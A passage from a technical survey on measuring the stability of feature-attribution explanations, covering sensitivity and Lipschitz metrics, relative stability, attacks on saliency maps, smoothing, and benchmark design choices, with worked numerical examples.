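2. Draw changed inputs at random within the chosen radius.
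3. If the metric requires an unchanged prediction, run the model on each changed input and discard those that fail.
4. Explain each remaining input with the same method and settings.
5. Measure the distance between each new explanation and the original one, and divide it if the metric requires this.
6. Take the maximum or the mean.
7. Repeat for many original inputs and average the results.

Yeh and colleagues drew 50 changed inputs for each of 50 images, so testing each method required 2,550 explanations, including those for the original images. They also tested SmoothGrad, which averages the explanations of many noisy copies of an input. With 200 copies per explanation, one test of SmoothGrad on the plain gradient requires computing 510,000 gradients.

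Suppose a model has four features and the explanation of the original input is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). An evaluator tries two changes to the input.

| | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the input change | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| New explanation | (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.65, 0.15, 0.1, 0.1) |
| Distance from the original explanation | 0.283 | 0.071 |
| Distance divided by length | 2.83 | 3.54 |

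Max-sensitivity is 0.283, from the first change. The Lipschitz estimate is 3.54, from the second change, which moved the explanation less but changed the input only a fifth as much. Average sensitivity is 0.177 if both changes have equal weight.

### When the Lipschitz value has no upper limit

Yeh and colleagues point out that the Lipschitz value can be infinite even when max-sensitivity is finite. This can happen with the plain gradient of a network that uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network consists of linear pieces, and its gradient jumps where two pieces meet.

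The gradient of a continuous function can jump, as in this example with two inputs. At (20, 11.9) the function's value is 16 and its gradient is (1, 0), so only the first input appears to matter. At (20, 12.1) its value is 16.1 and its gradient is (0, 1), so only the second appears to matter. The distance between the gradients is 1.41 and the distance between the points is 0.2, so their ratio is 7.1. The gradient jumps where the second input is 12. The points (20, 11.999) and (20, 12.001) are closer to the jump and have the same two gradients, but their ratio is 707. The ratio keeps growing as the points approach the jump from either side, while the distance between the gradients stays at 1.41.

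An estimate from a sample is always finite, but near a jump it mostly depends on how close together the sampled points are, and drawing more points can raise it without limit. Max-sensitivity converges as the sample grows if the importance scores are bounded, which is why Yeh and colleagues prefer it.

Smoothing limits how much an explanation can change with the input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the Lipschitz value of SmoothGrad is at most the model's largest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the width of the added noise. The same limit applies to C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features. Adding more noise lowers this limit, which does not depend on the number of input features.

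### Relative stability

In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022), Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues changed the Lipschitz estimate in two ways. First, they replaced the distance between explanations with the percentage change in each feature's score, because methods produce scores of very different sizes. Second, they proposed dividing by the change in the model's behaviour as an alternative to dividing by the change in the input. A model can give two similar inputs the same class but process them differently internally, and they argued that the explanations should then differ too.

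All three of their metrics have the same numerator:

N(z) = ‖(a(x) − a(z)) / a(x)‖

The division inside the bars is done separately for each feature. The metrics are the largest values, over the changed inputs z, of

relative input stability: N(z) / max(‖(x − z) / x‖, ε_min)

relative representation stability: N(z) / max(‖(h(x) − h(z)) / h(x)‖, ε_min)

relative output stability: N(z) / max(‖s(x) − s(z)‖, ε_min)

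Here h(x) is the model's internal representation of the input, such as the values in a hidden layer, and s(x) is the model's logits, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities. Despite the names, a higher value means a less stable explanation. The comparison includes only changed inputs that the model assigns to the same class as the original input.

In the example above, the percentage changes give N = 2.02 for the first change and 0.51 for the second. The first change moved 0.2 of importance from the first feature to the second. The loss and the gain contribute equally to the ordinary distance, but as percentages they are −29% and +200%, so the less important second feature accounts for 98% of N².

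Suppose every feature of the original input is 1, and the logits move by 0.5 after the first change and by 0.2 after the second. The ratios for relative input stability are then 20.2 and 25.3, so the second change determines the result. The ratios for relative output stability are 4.04 and 2.53, so the first change determines the result.

The constant ε_min prevents division by zero, but it can also determine the result. If a changed input leaves the logits unchanged and N is 0.01, an ε_min of 0.000001 gives a value of 10,000. The formulas have no such protection in the numerator, so a feature with an original score of exactly zero causes a division by zero. Software needs a rule for this case, and the rule can affect the ranking.

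The idea of measuring stability against a representation is older. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) introduced models that produce their own explanations, and required those explanations to change slowly relative to concepts extracted from the input, such as strokes in a handwritten digit, rather than to single pixels.

Agarwal and colleagues tested their metrics on three tabular datasets about people, using 100 cases from each and 50 changed versions of each case. SmoothGrad was the most stable method on the representation and output metrics. Relative input stability had the lowest median for every method, but the three metrics divide by different quantities, so the lower values don't show that explanations are more stable with respect to inputs.

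### Choices that affect the result

#### Radius

Max-sensitivity cannot fall as the radius grows, because the larger neighbourhood contains the smaller one. The same radius can also describe very different neighbourhoods, depending on how distance is measured. Yeh and colleagues set r to 0.1 and let every pixel change by up to that amount. The Euclidean length of such a change can reach 2.8 for a digit image with 784 pixels, and 38.8 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. Limiting the length itself to 0.1 would allow only a tiny fraction of these changes, so a study needs to report both the radius and how it measured distance.

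#### Noise

Adding random noise to an input rarely finds the worst case. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for it with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next input. They allowed 200 calls per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP because these take longer to compute. A shorter search tends to find a lower maximum, which makes LIME and SHAP look more stable, but the researchers still concluded that such methods are less stable than gradient methods.

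If an evaluator adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to all 150,528 values of a photograph, the length of the change is almost always within 0.3 of 38.8. The Lipschitz estimate divides by this length, which is nearly constant, so it will rank methods much as max-sensitivity does. The two metrics disagreed in the four-feature example because one change was five times as long as the other.

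The right amount of noise also depends on the data. In LATEC, Klein and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.1 for the Lipschitz estimate on everyday photographs and satellite images, but 0.0002 on retina scans. They adjusted a metric's settings when its scores barely separated the methods, and fixed the settings before computing any rankings. These adjustments make a metric more informative, but low ranks on two datasets may then refer to very different disturbances.

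#### Distance between explanations

Like the complexity metrics, most of these formulas ignore where a feature lies. If all the importance in a heatmap moves from one pixel to the next, a viewer would hardly notice, but the distance is 1.41, the same as if it had moved to the opposite corner. Measures based on rank can instead miss real changes. In the four-feature example, the first feature is the most important before and after both changes, so a check of the top feature would show perfect stability.

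#### Normalisation

Without normalisation, a method whose attribution scores are ten times smaller looks ten times more stable on max-sensitivity and on the Lipschitz estimate. Yeh and colleagues therefore scale every explanation to a length of 1. Two scaled explanations can differ by at most 2, and they differ by 1.41 if they share no important features. On ImageNet photographs, multiplying the gradient by the input gave a max-sensitivity of 1.16, so a small change to the photograph could replace much of the explanation. SmoothGrad reduced the figure to 0.59.

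Scaling also hides instability in the overall size of the scores. If a small change to the input doubles every score, the scaled explanation stays the same and its sensitivity is zero.

#### Number of samples

If we sample too few inputs, we underestimate the maximum change in the explanation. Suppose that 5% of the inputs within the radius cause a large change. The table shows how likely a random sample of inputs is to miss all of them.

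| Changed inputs drawn | Chance of missing the unstable region | Where used |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | LATEC, Lipschitz estimate on images |
| 10 | 60% | LATEC, max-sensitivity and relative stability |
| 20 | 36% | Pereira and colleagues |
| 50 | 8% | Yeh and colleagues; Agarwal and colleagues |

A mean has no such bias, although it is less precise with a small sample. Because the bias affects every method, the ranking can still be correct if all methods receive the same number of samples, and preferably the same changed inputs. Klein and colleagues used small samples because they found that a stable Lipschitz estimate would need far more than 40 GB of graphics memory.

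Some methods also use random numbers of their own, so two explanations of the same input differ. In LATEC, LIME and Kernel SHAP estimated the importance of 196 image patches from only 10 altered copies of the image. This sampling noise probably causes part of the sensitivity that LATEC reports for them. An evaluator can measure the noise by explaining the unchanged input several times.

#### Unchanged predictions

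The definitions differ on whether a changed input counts if the model's prediction changes too. Bhatt and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues exclude such inputs, while the formulas for max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate include them. Excluding them can lower the maximum but not raise it, and has the largest effect on inputs near a decision boundary, where few neighbours may remain. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as an unchanged prediction, since a classifier that drops from 95% to 51% certainty still predicts the same class. For a model that outputs a number, such as a credit score, almost no neighbour has exactly the same output, so the evaluator has to choose a tolerance.

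Evaluators who include inputs whose predicted class changes should explain the same class before and after the change. Otherwise they may compare the reasons for "dog" with the reasons for "wolf" and count the difference as instability. How to measure a change in an explanation is a separate question from whether the explanation should stay the same when the model itself reacts to the changed input.

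### Categorical features and text

Small random changes make little sense for a feature with a few fixed values. The loan applicant's three missed payments can become two or four but not 3.05. Categories such as "renter" and "owner" usually enter a model as separate columns containing 0 or 1, as they did in Pereira and colleagues' data. Noise might change a renter's values to 0.97 for renter and 0.04 for owner, which no real applicant could have. A decision tree that splits the renter column at 0.5 would treat 0.97 as 1, so the test would not show how the explanation depends on that category. Switching from renter to owner moves the input a distance of 1.41, far outside a typical radius.

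Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola avoid impossible inputs in their second version of the Lipschitz estimate by taking the maximum only over other real cases in the dataset that lie within the radius. They applied it to COMPAS, a categorical dataset about criminal defendants, with about 600 test cases as possible neighbours. This version takes little compute, but they describe it as weaker. An unusual person may have no neighbours within the radius, which leaves the metric undefined for that person. Identical cases must also be excluded, since the distance between them is zero.

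Features can also be altered one at a time. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes how Pawlicki tested SHAP by shuffling a feature's values at random, replacing them with the median, and adding Gaussian noise. Shuffling keeps each value realistic but can produce unrealistic combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The median doesn't work for categories like occupation because they have no order.

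These measures need further changes for text. An evaluator can replace a word with a synonym or add noise to the numerical vectors that represent the words inside the model. Replacing a word produces a readable sentence, but a small change in wording can alter the meaning, and the size of the input change is no longer obvious. The denominators of relative output stability and relative representation stability still work because they use the model's own values. If a replacement changes the number of words, the two explanations have different numbers of scores, and the evaluator has to match them up before measuring the distance between them. Adding noise gives an input change of clear size, but the altered vectors may not correspond to any words. Klein and colleagues left language out of LATEC partly because it needs its own metrics.

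### How the metrics split in LATEC

LATEC includes the Lipschitz estimate, max-sensitivity and the three relative metrics. Its sixth robustness metric, continuity, is measured by shifting the image sideways in steps and is less closely related to the others. Klein and colleagues tested 17 methods on images, and the table shows the ranks of four of them and their average ranks for low complexity.

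| Method | Lipschitz estimate | Max-sensitivity | Relative input | Relative output | Relative representation | Low complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 3.0 |
| Expected Gradients | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17.0 |
| Plain gradient | 7 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12.3 |
| Gradient times input | 5 | 4 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 4.3 |

A researcher who measured robustness only with max-sensitivity would recommend Integrated Gradients, while one who used only relative stability would recommend Expected Gradients. The same reversal occurs on LATEC's 3D data.

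Spearman's rank correlation, calculated from the published ranks, is 0.94 between the Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity, and above 0.99 between relative input and relative representation stability. Between the Lipschitz estimate and relative input stability, it is −0.04 across all methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, which take the last two places on all five metrics. Without those two, it is −0.51, so the other 15 methods tend to do badly on one of these metrics if they do well on the other.

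The formulas may explain why the metrics agree so closely within each group, although nobody has tested this on LATEC's data. For a given input and change, the denominators are the same for every explanation method, because they depend only on the input and the model. Differences between methods therefore come from the numerators. The Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity share one numerator, the distance between explanations, while the three relative metrics share another, the percentage change in the explanation. Dividing by the model's behaviour, which was the purpose of two of the relative metrics, would therefore have little influence on how they rank methods for the same model.

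The percentage change becomes very large for scores near zero. Suppose a sparse explanation and an even one both change slightly:

| | Sparse explanation | Even explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| After | (0.96, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.30, 0.20, 0.25, 0.25) |
| Distance | 0.014 | 0.071 |
| Percentage change (N) | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The sparse explanation is five times as stable when change is measured by distance, but much less stable when change is measured by percentage, because one negligible score doubled. A sparse heatmap contains thousands of negligible scores.

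LATEC's ranks fit this account. The five methods with the lowest complexity are LRP, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation. They take five of the top six places on the Lipschitz estimate, but places 11 to 15 on relative input stability. Expected Gradients, which has the highest complexity, ranks first on all the relative metrics. Klein and colleagues suggest a similar reason for LRP's low robustness: it scores few pixels, and those scores can change rapidly in relative terms.

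The plain gradient and the gradient times the input are useful to compare because they differ only in the multiplication. Multiplying by the input produces near-zero scores wherever a pixel's value is close to zero, and the method's rank on the relative metrics drops from third to fourteenth. LATEC's processing may have strengthened the effect, since it kept only positive scores and so could turn every negative score into an exact zero.

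Randomness may also have lowered Expected Gradients' ranks on the Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity. The method draws random baselines, and LATEC used 40 samples per explanation, so some of the change in its explanations may come from the random draws rather than from the change in the input.

An evaluator can test whether near-zero scores cause Integrated Gradients' low relative ranks by dividing the distance by the length of the whole original explanation instead of dividing feature by feature. This still corrects for differences in scale, but near-zero scores no longer dominate. In the example above, it gives 0.015 for the sparse explanation and 0.14 for the even one, which ranks them in the same order as the plain distance does. If Integrated Gradients rose again under this version, near-zero scores would be the likely cause.

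## Separating an unstable explanation from an unstable model

The metrics in the previous section measure how much an explanation changes, but not why. The model may process the changed input differently, in which case a faithful explanation has to change too. The explanation method may also describe the model badly, or it may use random numbers, which make its results differ between runs on the same input. A sensitivity score combines these effects, so a ranking based on it can penalise a method for a property of the model.

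### When an explanation should change

Suppose a bank sets a credit limit equal to the smaller of two amounts, one based on income and one on savings. The table shows the figures for two applicants, in thousands of dollars.

| Applicant | Income-based amount | Savings-based amount | Credit limit | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.0 | (1, 0) |
| Ben | 20.1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | (0, 1) |

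The applicants are almost identical and have the same limit, but income determines Ana's limit and savings determine Ben's. The gradient switches from one input to the other at the function's kink, where the two amounts are equal, so its sensitivity is high. An explanation of (0.5, 0.5) for everyone would have zero sensitivity, but it would wrongly imply that a little more in savings would raise Ana's limit.

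The gradient's accuracy depends on the size of the change it is used to predict. The next table compares its predictions with the actual change in the limit when the savings-based amount falls.

| Fall in savings-based amount | Ana, predicted | Ana, actual | Ben, predicted | Ben, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0 | −3.9 | −4 | −4 |

For the small fall, the model responds differently to the two applicants and the explanations match it exactly, so the instability comes from the model. For the large fall, the model responds almost identically to both applicants, but the explanations' predictions are 4 apart, so at least one explanation must be wrong. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that if an explanation's predictions change much more between neighbouring inputs than the model's outputs do, the explanation must be unfaithful somewhere in that neighbourhood.

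### Attacks on saliency maps

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that an attacker can change a saliency map without changing the prediction. They attacked the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP, using 512 photographs that a small ImageNet network classified correctly. At each of 300 steps, their algorithm shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that most alters the map, while keeping every pixel close to its original value. It then returns the image whose map changed most among those the network still assigns to the original class. One version lowers the importance of the pixels that originally mattered most, and another moves the map's centre of mass. A third concentrates importance in a region the attacker chooses. In one photograph, it moved the importance from a trailer truck to a cloud above it.

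When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered the brightness of every pixel by 8 levels, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. The overall shape of the maps hardly changed, so this figure partly reflects importance moving between nearby pixels. The deliberate attacks were far more effective than these random changes, and Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

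Ghorbani and colleagues trace unstable explanations to the model's curvature and its number of inputs. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so changing the input doesn't change its gradient explanation. In a curved model, a small input change δ shifts the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. For a weighted sum passed through one curved function, the largest relative shift is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. If the weight vector has length 1 and all d weights are equal in size, that sum is √d, which is 28 for a digit image with 784 pixels and 388 for a colour photograph with 150,528 values. Consistent with this, the attacks had less effect on the small images of CIFAR-10.

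In that simple model, the input change that most affects the explanation also most affects the prediction. In deep networks these two changes can be at right angles, so a steady prediction does not prove that the model is processing the input in the same way. The gradient correctly describes the network at both images, and the maps differ because the network's slopes differ between them. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore do not consider the methods broken.

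Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the entire map. They searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖a(x′) − target map‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, the second keeps the network's output steady, and γ sets the balance between them. In one example, they altered a photograph of a dog so that its explanation matched that of a cat. They attacked six methods, including Integrated Gradients and LRP, using 100 ImageNet photographs for each. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. The results were comparable for three other networks and for CIFAR-10.

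Their explanation is geometric. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, the gradient turns sharply as an input moves along it. In the bank example, all applicants with a limit of 20 lie on an L-shaped line, and the gradient turns by 90 degrees at the corner. Networks with ReLU units have many such corners. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced these units with softplus, a rounded version whose parameter β controls how sharp the bend is, and proved that

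change in the normalised gradient ≤ β × C × distance along the surface

where C depends on the network's weights. A smaller β therefore limits how far an attacker can shift the explanation. In their experiments, calculating the explanation on a copy of the network with a low β recovered the original maps, and needed only one pass forward and back, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. But the resulting map describes the smoothed copy, which is not quite the network that made the prediction.

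Later experiments changed the model and the method separately. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) kept Integrated Gradients but retrained the models with a penalty for unstable attributions, which made the explanations much more resistant to Ghorbani's attacks. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) compared methods on ordinarily trained models and found that two smoothed gradients withstood attacks better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on most measures. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) concludes that stability belongs to the combination of model and method, not to either alone.

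Yeh and colleagues also found that adversarial training of a digit-recognition network lowered the sensitivity of all eight explanations they tested and made them more faithful by their measure. Scale may explain part of both improvements. Some of the ordinary network's sensitivities exceed 2, which is impossible for explanations scaled to a length of 1, so smaller gradients alone would lower the sensitivity. Their faithfulness measure also uses squared changes in output, which shrink when the model reacts less to changes in the input.

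### Whether smoothing makes explanations better

Yeh and colleagues themselves raise an objection to reducing instability when much of it comes from the model. Some explanations change because the model is sensitive, or because they measure slopes, which can vary more than the output does. Making these explanations steadier could make them less faithful and closer to the uninformative constant explanation.

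They reply that moderate smoothing can lower sensitivity and unfaithfulness together. They measure unfaithfulness as infidelity:

infidelity(x) = E[(I · a(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

I is a random change that removes part of the input, such as a square patch of an image. I · a(x) is the effect the explanation predicts, f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual effect, and E is the average over many such changes. Smoothing takes a weighted average over neighbouring inputs, as SmoothGrad does.

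In the bank example, smoothing over a wide area would give Ana an explanation of about (0.5, 0.5). If one amount at a time rises or falls by 4, her original gradient has an infidelity of 7.6 and the smoothed one 3.8. If the changes are 0.05, the original gradient has an infidelity of 0 and the smoothed one 0.0006. The smoothed gradient is therefore more accurate for large changes but less accurate for small ones.

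Yeh and colleagues prove two results. The max-sensitivity of a smoothed explanation is at most the weighted average of the max-sensitivities in the neighbourhood. And, under certain conditions,

infidelity after smoothing ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity in the neighbourhood

C₁ is small if the model's response to the changes I varies little between neighbours compared with the errors of the explanations. C₂ is at most 1, and is small if the errors of neighbouring explanations have opposite signs and cancel out. The theorem guarantees an improvement on the neighbourhood's average only if C₂ is less than 1 − 2√C₁. For example, when C₁ is 0.01, C₂ must be below 0.8. The paper allows C₁ to be as high as 0.71, but the formula gives no guarantee when C₁ is 0.25 or more, because the denominator is then zero or negative. The argument for smoothing is thus strongest when the explanation is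 much less stable than the model.

The table shows some of their experimental results.

| Dataset and explanation | Max-sensitivity, original | Max-sensitivity, smoothed | Infidelity, original | Infidelity, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient times input | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient times input | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
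| ImageNet, Integrated Gradients | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Smoothing greatly reduced both sensitivity and infidelity on the handwritten digits of MNIST. On ImageNet it halved sensitivity but barely affected infidelity, and on CIFAR-10 it left the gradient's sensitivity unchanged. As Yeh and colleagues widened the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose, so the objection holds for heavy smoothing.

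*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) found a trade-off with a different technique, which smooths explanations using repeated sampling and a statistical test. The smoothing slightly lowered some methods' usual faithfulness scores but clearly raised their scores on new metrics for faithfulness under noise.

LATEC's results are less favourable to smoothing. The study applied SmoothGrad to five methods on images, including Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, and found no substantial improvement in faithfulness or robustness. Complexity fell substantially for three of the five. Klein and colleagues suggest that the maps became more localised, but their complexity metrics don't measure location, so the importance must also have become concentrated in fewer pixels.

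The two studies largely agree on faithfulness for photographs, since Yeh and colleagues also found almost no gain on ImageNet. They conflict on robustness, but LATEC includes metrics based on percentage changes, which behave very differently from max-sensitivity, and the studies may have used different amounts of noise. In a separate LATEC test on ImageNet, adding noise to the samples inside Expected Gradients improved robustness and reduced complexity. A comparison should therefore treat the smoothed version of a method as a separate entry and report its noise level.

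### Defining similar inputs by the model's output

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to remove the model's influence by changing which inputs the test compares. They argue that two images that look alike to a person, or have similar pixel values, may not be alike to the model. For one image, they found that adding random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the predicted class of about half the noisy copies, and noise of up to 0.06 changed it for 85%.

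They call an input z similar to x if it meets two conditions:

|F(x) − F(z)| ≤ δ and ‖x − z‖ ≤ ρ

F is the logit of the class predicted for x. Their metric, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average distance between explanations over similar inputs:

OSR(x) = E‖a(x) − a(z)‖

A lower OSR means a more robust explanation. OSR uses the change in the logits only to select inputs, whereas relative output stability divides by it.

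To find similar inputs, Kiourti and colleagues use a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The training works as follows:

1. Make about 1,500 copies of the image to be explained and use them as the real images, so that the generator learns to produce close variants of it.
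2. Pass each generated image through the model being explained, whose weights stay fixed.
3. Add a penalty to the generator's loss that depends on the difference between the original and generated logits, and another that favours the original class.
4. Explain the generated images and average the distances from the original explanation.

Each image needs its own GAN. Training took about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

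They tested the metric on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. For each dataset, they trained one model properly and stopped another after one or two passes through the data. The properly trained model and the undertrained one reached accuracies of 99% and 69% on MNIST, 84% and 57% on CIFAR-10, and 95% and 77% on the X-rays. They reasoned that a metric that describes only the explanation method should rank the methods identically for both models. Bhatt and colleagues' version of sensitivity ranked them differently, as these examples show.

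| Dataset | Method | Sensitivity rank, well-trained model | Sensitivity rank, badly trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SmoothGrad | 2nd | 1st |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | Last | 4th |
| Chest X-rays | Guided backpropagation | 3rd | Last |

OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both models on every dataset. By this measure, SmoothGrad was the second most robust method, but it had the lowest faithfulness. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less robust and more faithful. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether this reflects a general trade-off between robustness and faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues' results on MNIST are evidence against one.

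Ranking the explanation methods in the same order for two models is weak evidence that OSR has separated the method's instability from the model's. A constant explanation would also rank first for every model, and a method with small scores might too, because the formula does not normalise the scores.

The similarity test is also loose. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately chose a high δ, the limit on how far the logit may drop, and their examples use 5. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 5 lowers a probability of 99.9% to 87%. As printed, the logit penalty disappears once the logit falls by δ or more, so it does not enforce the limit by itself, although the paper reports that the generated images stayed within it.

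Two inputs can also have similar outputs despite a kink between them. Ana and Ben have the same credit limit, so they count as similar, but their correct explanations for small changes are opposites. Dombrowski's manipulated images would count as similar to the originals too, because their outputs hardly changed. OSR corrects for differences in the model's output but not in its slopes.

Written explanations have no scores to compare, so they need a different test. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes one by Wiegreffe and colleagues for models that produce a prediction and a written explanation together. The researchers add increasing amounts of noise to the input and check whether the predictions and explanations become unstable at the same noise levels. If only one becomes unstable at a given level, the explanation probably has little to do with the prediction.

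### Randomness in the method

LIME and Kernel SHAP add sampling noise of their own. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that Kernel SHAP's scores depend on both the random seed and the background data, which supply the values of absent features. It also notes that stability studies often rerun everything, including model training, and report one overall spread. Differences between models then can't be distinguished from noise in the explanation method.

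*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures the noise in LIME alone by repeating the explanation of an unchanged input and calculating Spearman's rho between every pair of runs. With R runs, the consistency is

consistency = 2 / (R(R − 1)) × Σ rho(run a, run b), over all pairs a < b

Ten runs give 45 pairs to compare, and the result is 1 if every run ranks the features identically. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* addresses the more practical question of how far down the ranking the order remains reliable. A lender who has to list four reasons for a refusal needs a stable order for only the top four features.

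The amount of noise varies between methods. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) ran TreeSHAP, which calculates SHAP values for decision trees without random sampling, ten times on the same input and found a variance of 0.000. Kernel SHAP's variance was 0.007, compared with 0.145 between different models. Noise was therefore a small part of the disagreement in that study, but it can be much larger when a method draws few samples, as LIME and Kernel SHAP did in LATEC. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) uses LIME's variation between seeds as a "seed-noise floor" against which it judges other changes in the explanation.

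An evaluator can subtract this noise from a sensitivity score, but has to use squared distances. Suppose the variance of the explanation between runs, V, is about the same for the original and the changed input. The average squared distance between two runs on the same input is then 2V. The average squared distance between a run on the original and a run on the changed input is 2V plus the squared distance between the long-run average explanations for the two inputs. If these two average squared distances are 0.06 and 0.10, the real change is √(0.10 − 0.06), or 0.2, whereas the uncorrected figure would be √0.10, or 0.32.

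This subtraction does not work for a maximum, which tends to rise as noisy draws are added. For max-sensitivity, the evaluator can instead report the largest distance among the same number of runs on the unchanged input. Using one seed for every explanation only hides the noise, since a user with another seed will get different scores.

### Reporting the three sources separately

An evaluator can compare the sources on one scale by converting explanations into predicted effects on the model's output, as in the table for Ana and Ben. For a gradient, the predicted effect is the gradient times the change in the features. For a method whose scores are contributions relative to a baseline, the predicted effect of setting some features to their baseline values is the sum of those features' scores.

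1. Explain each original input at least ten times with different seeds. Report the mean squared difference between the predicted effects of two runs as the method's randomness.
2. Draw the changed inputs once and use them for every method. Record whether the predicted class stays the same and how far the output moves, and report cases with a changed class separately.
3. Remove the same features from the original and the changed input, and record how much the model's actual response differs between them. The mean square of this difference describes the model, so it is the same for every method.
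4. Calculate how much the predicted effect differs between the two inputs, and subtract the difference in the actual response. Report the mean square of the result, with and without the randomness from step 1, as the method's error.
5. Repeat the procedure on models trained with other seeds, and on an adversarially trained model if possible.

Step 5 works best as a crossed design, in which every model is explained with every explanation seed. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) used such a design for two other sources of variation, combining seven data samples with seven training seeds. When it explained only the best single model, the choice of model accounted for 40.6% of the variance in the results and the data for 37.6%.

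The removals should be about as large as the changes users care about, because the bank example gave opposite answers for sizes of 0.05 and 4. This test also has the weaknesses of all removal tests, so it is worth repeating steps 3 and 4 with a second baseline value.

The table shows invented results for two methods on one model.

| Mean squared difference in predicted or actual effect | Gradient | LIME |
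|---|---|---|
| Method's randomness (step 1) | 0 | 0.06 |
| Change in the model's response (step 3) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Method's error, including randomness (step 4) | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Method's error, without randomness (step 4) | 0.07 | 0.03 |

LIME has the larger error at first, but two-thirds of it is sampling noise. Averaging more runs would reduce that noise but would not change the gradient's error.

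## Choosing the methods, models, data and settings

A comparison of explanation methods has four factors: the methods, the models, the datasets and the metrics. Each score rates one method by one metric, for one model trained on one dataset, so three methods, three models, 32 datasets and five metrics produce 1,440 scores. The evaluator chooses what to include for each factor and which settings to use for each combination, and these choices can favour one method over another.

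### Changing one factor at a time

Suppose one team measures the average sensitivity of LIME on a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) and gets 0.30. Another team measures Kernel SHAP on a logistic regression and gets 0.40. LIME looks more stable, but the gap could come from the models. The full grid, with invented numbers, gives a different answer:

| Average sensitivity | Logistic regression | Random forest |
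|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Only the method changes within a column. LIME is 0.20 more stable on the logistic regression but 0.05 less stable on the random forest.

Statisticians call a design that fills every cell a full factorial design. Its advantage is that it repeats each one-factor comparison at every level of the other factors. A team that measured only the left column and LIME on the random forest would find that switching to Kernel SHAP adds 0.20 and switching to the random forest adds 0.10. Adding the two increases together, it would predict 0.50 for the empty cell, twice the real value.

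### Which methods can run on which models

Few comparisons test every method on every model, because many methods need a particular kind of model. Attention maps need a Transformer, so LATEC could use its three attention methods on only one of the three architectures it tested for each data type. Gradient methods don't work on decision trees, because a tree's output changes in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

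Missing results distort any summary that counts how often each method ranks first. *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024) compared six methods on neural networks but only three on XGBoost, a library that builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A method that estimates Shapley values by sampling had the lowest sensitivity on 38% of the datasets for neural networks and on 62% for XGBoost. It did not necessarily do better on XGBoost, because it was compared with fewer methods there. By chance alone, each method would rank first 17% of the time among six and 33% among three. The plain gradient, which ranked first on 52% of the datasets for neural networks, could not be included in the XGBoost comparison.

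An evaluator can either rank the methods separately for each type of model or keep only the methods that run on every type. Pereira and colleagues did the latter in their tabular benchmark, which is why it covers LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation. Its results therefore cannot help anyone choose a gradient method for a neural network.

### Tuning the methods fairly

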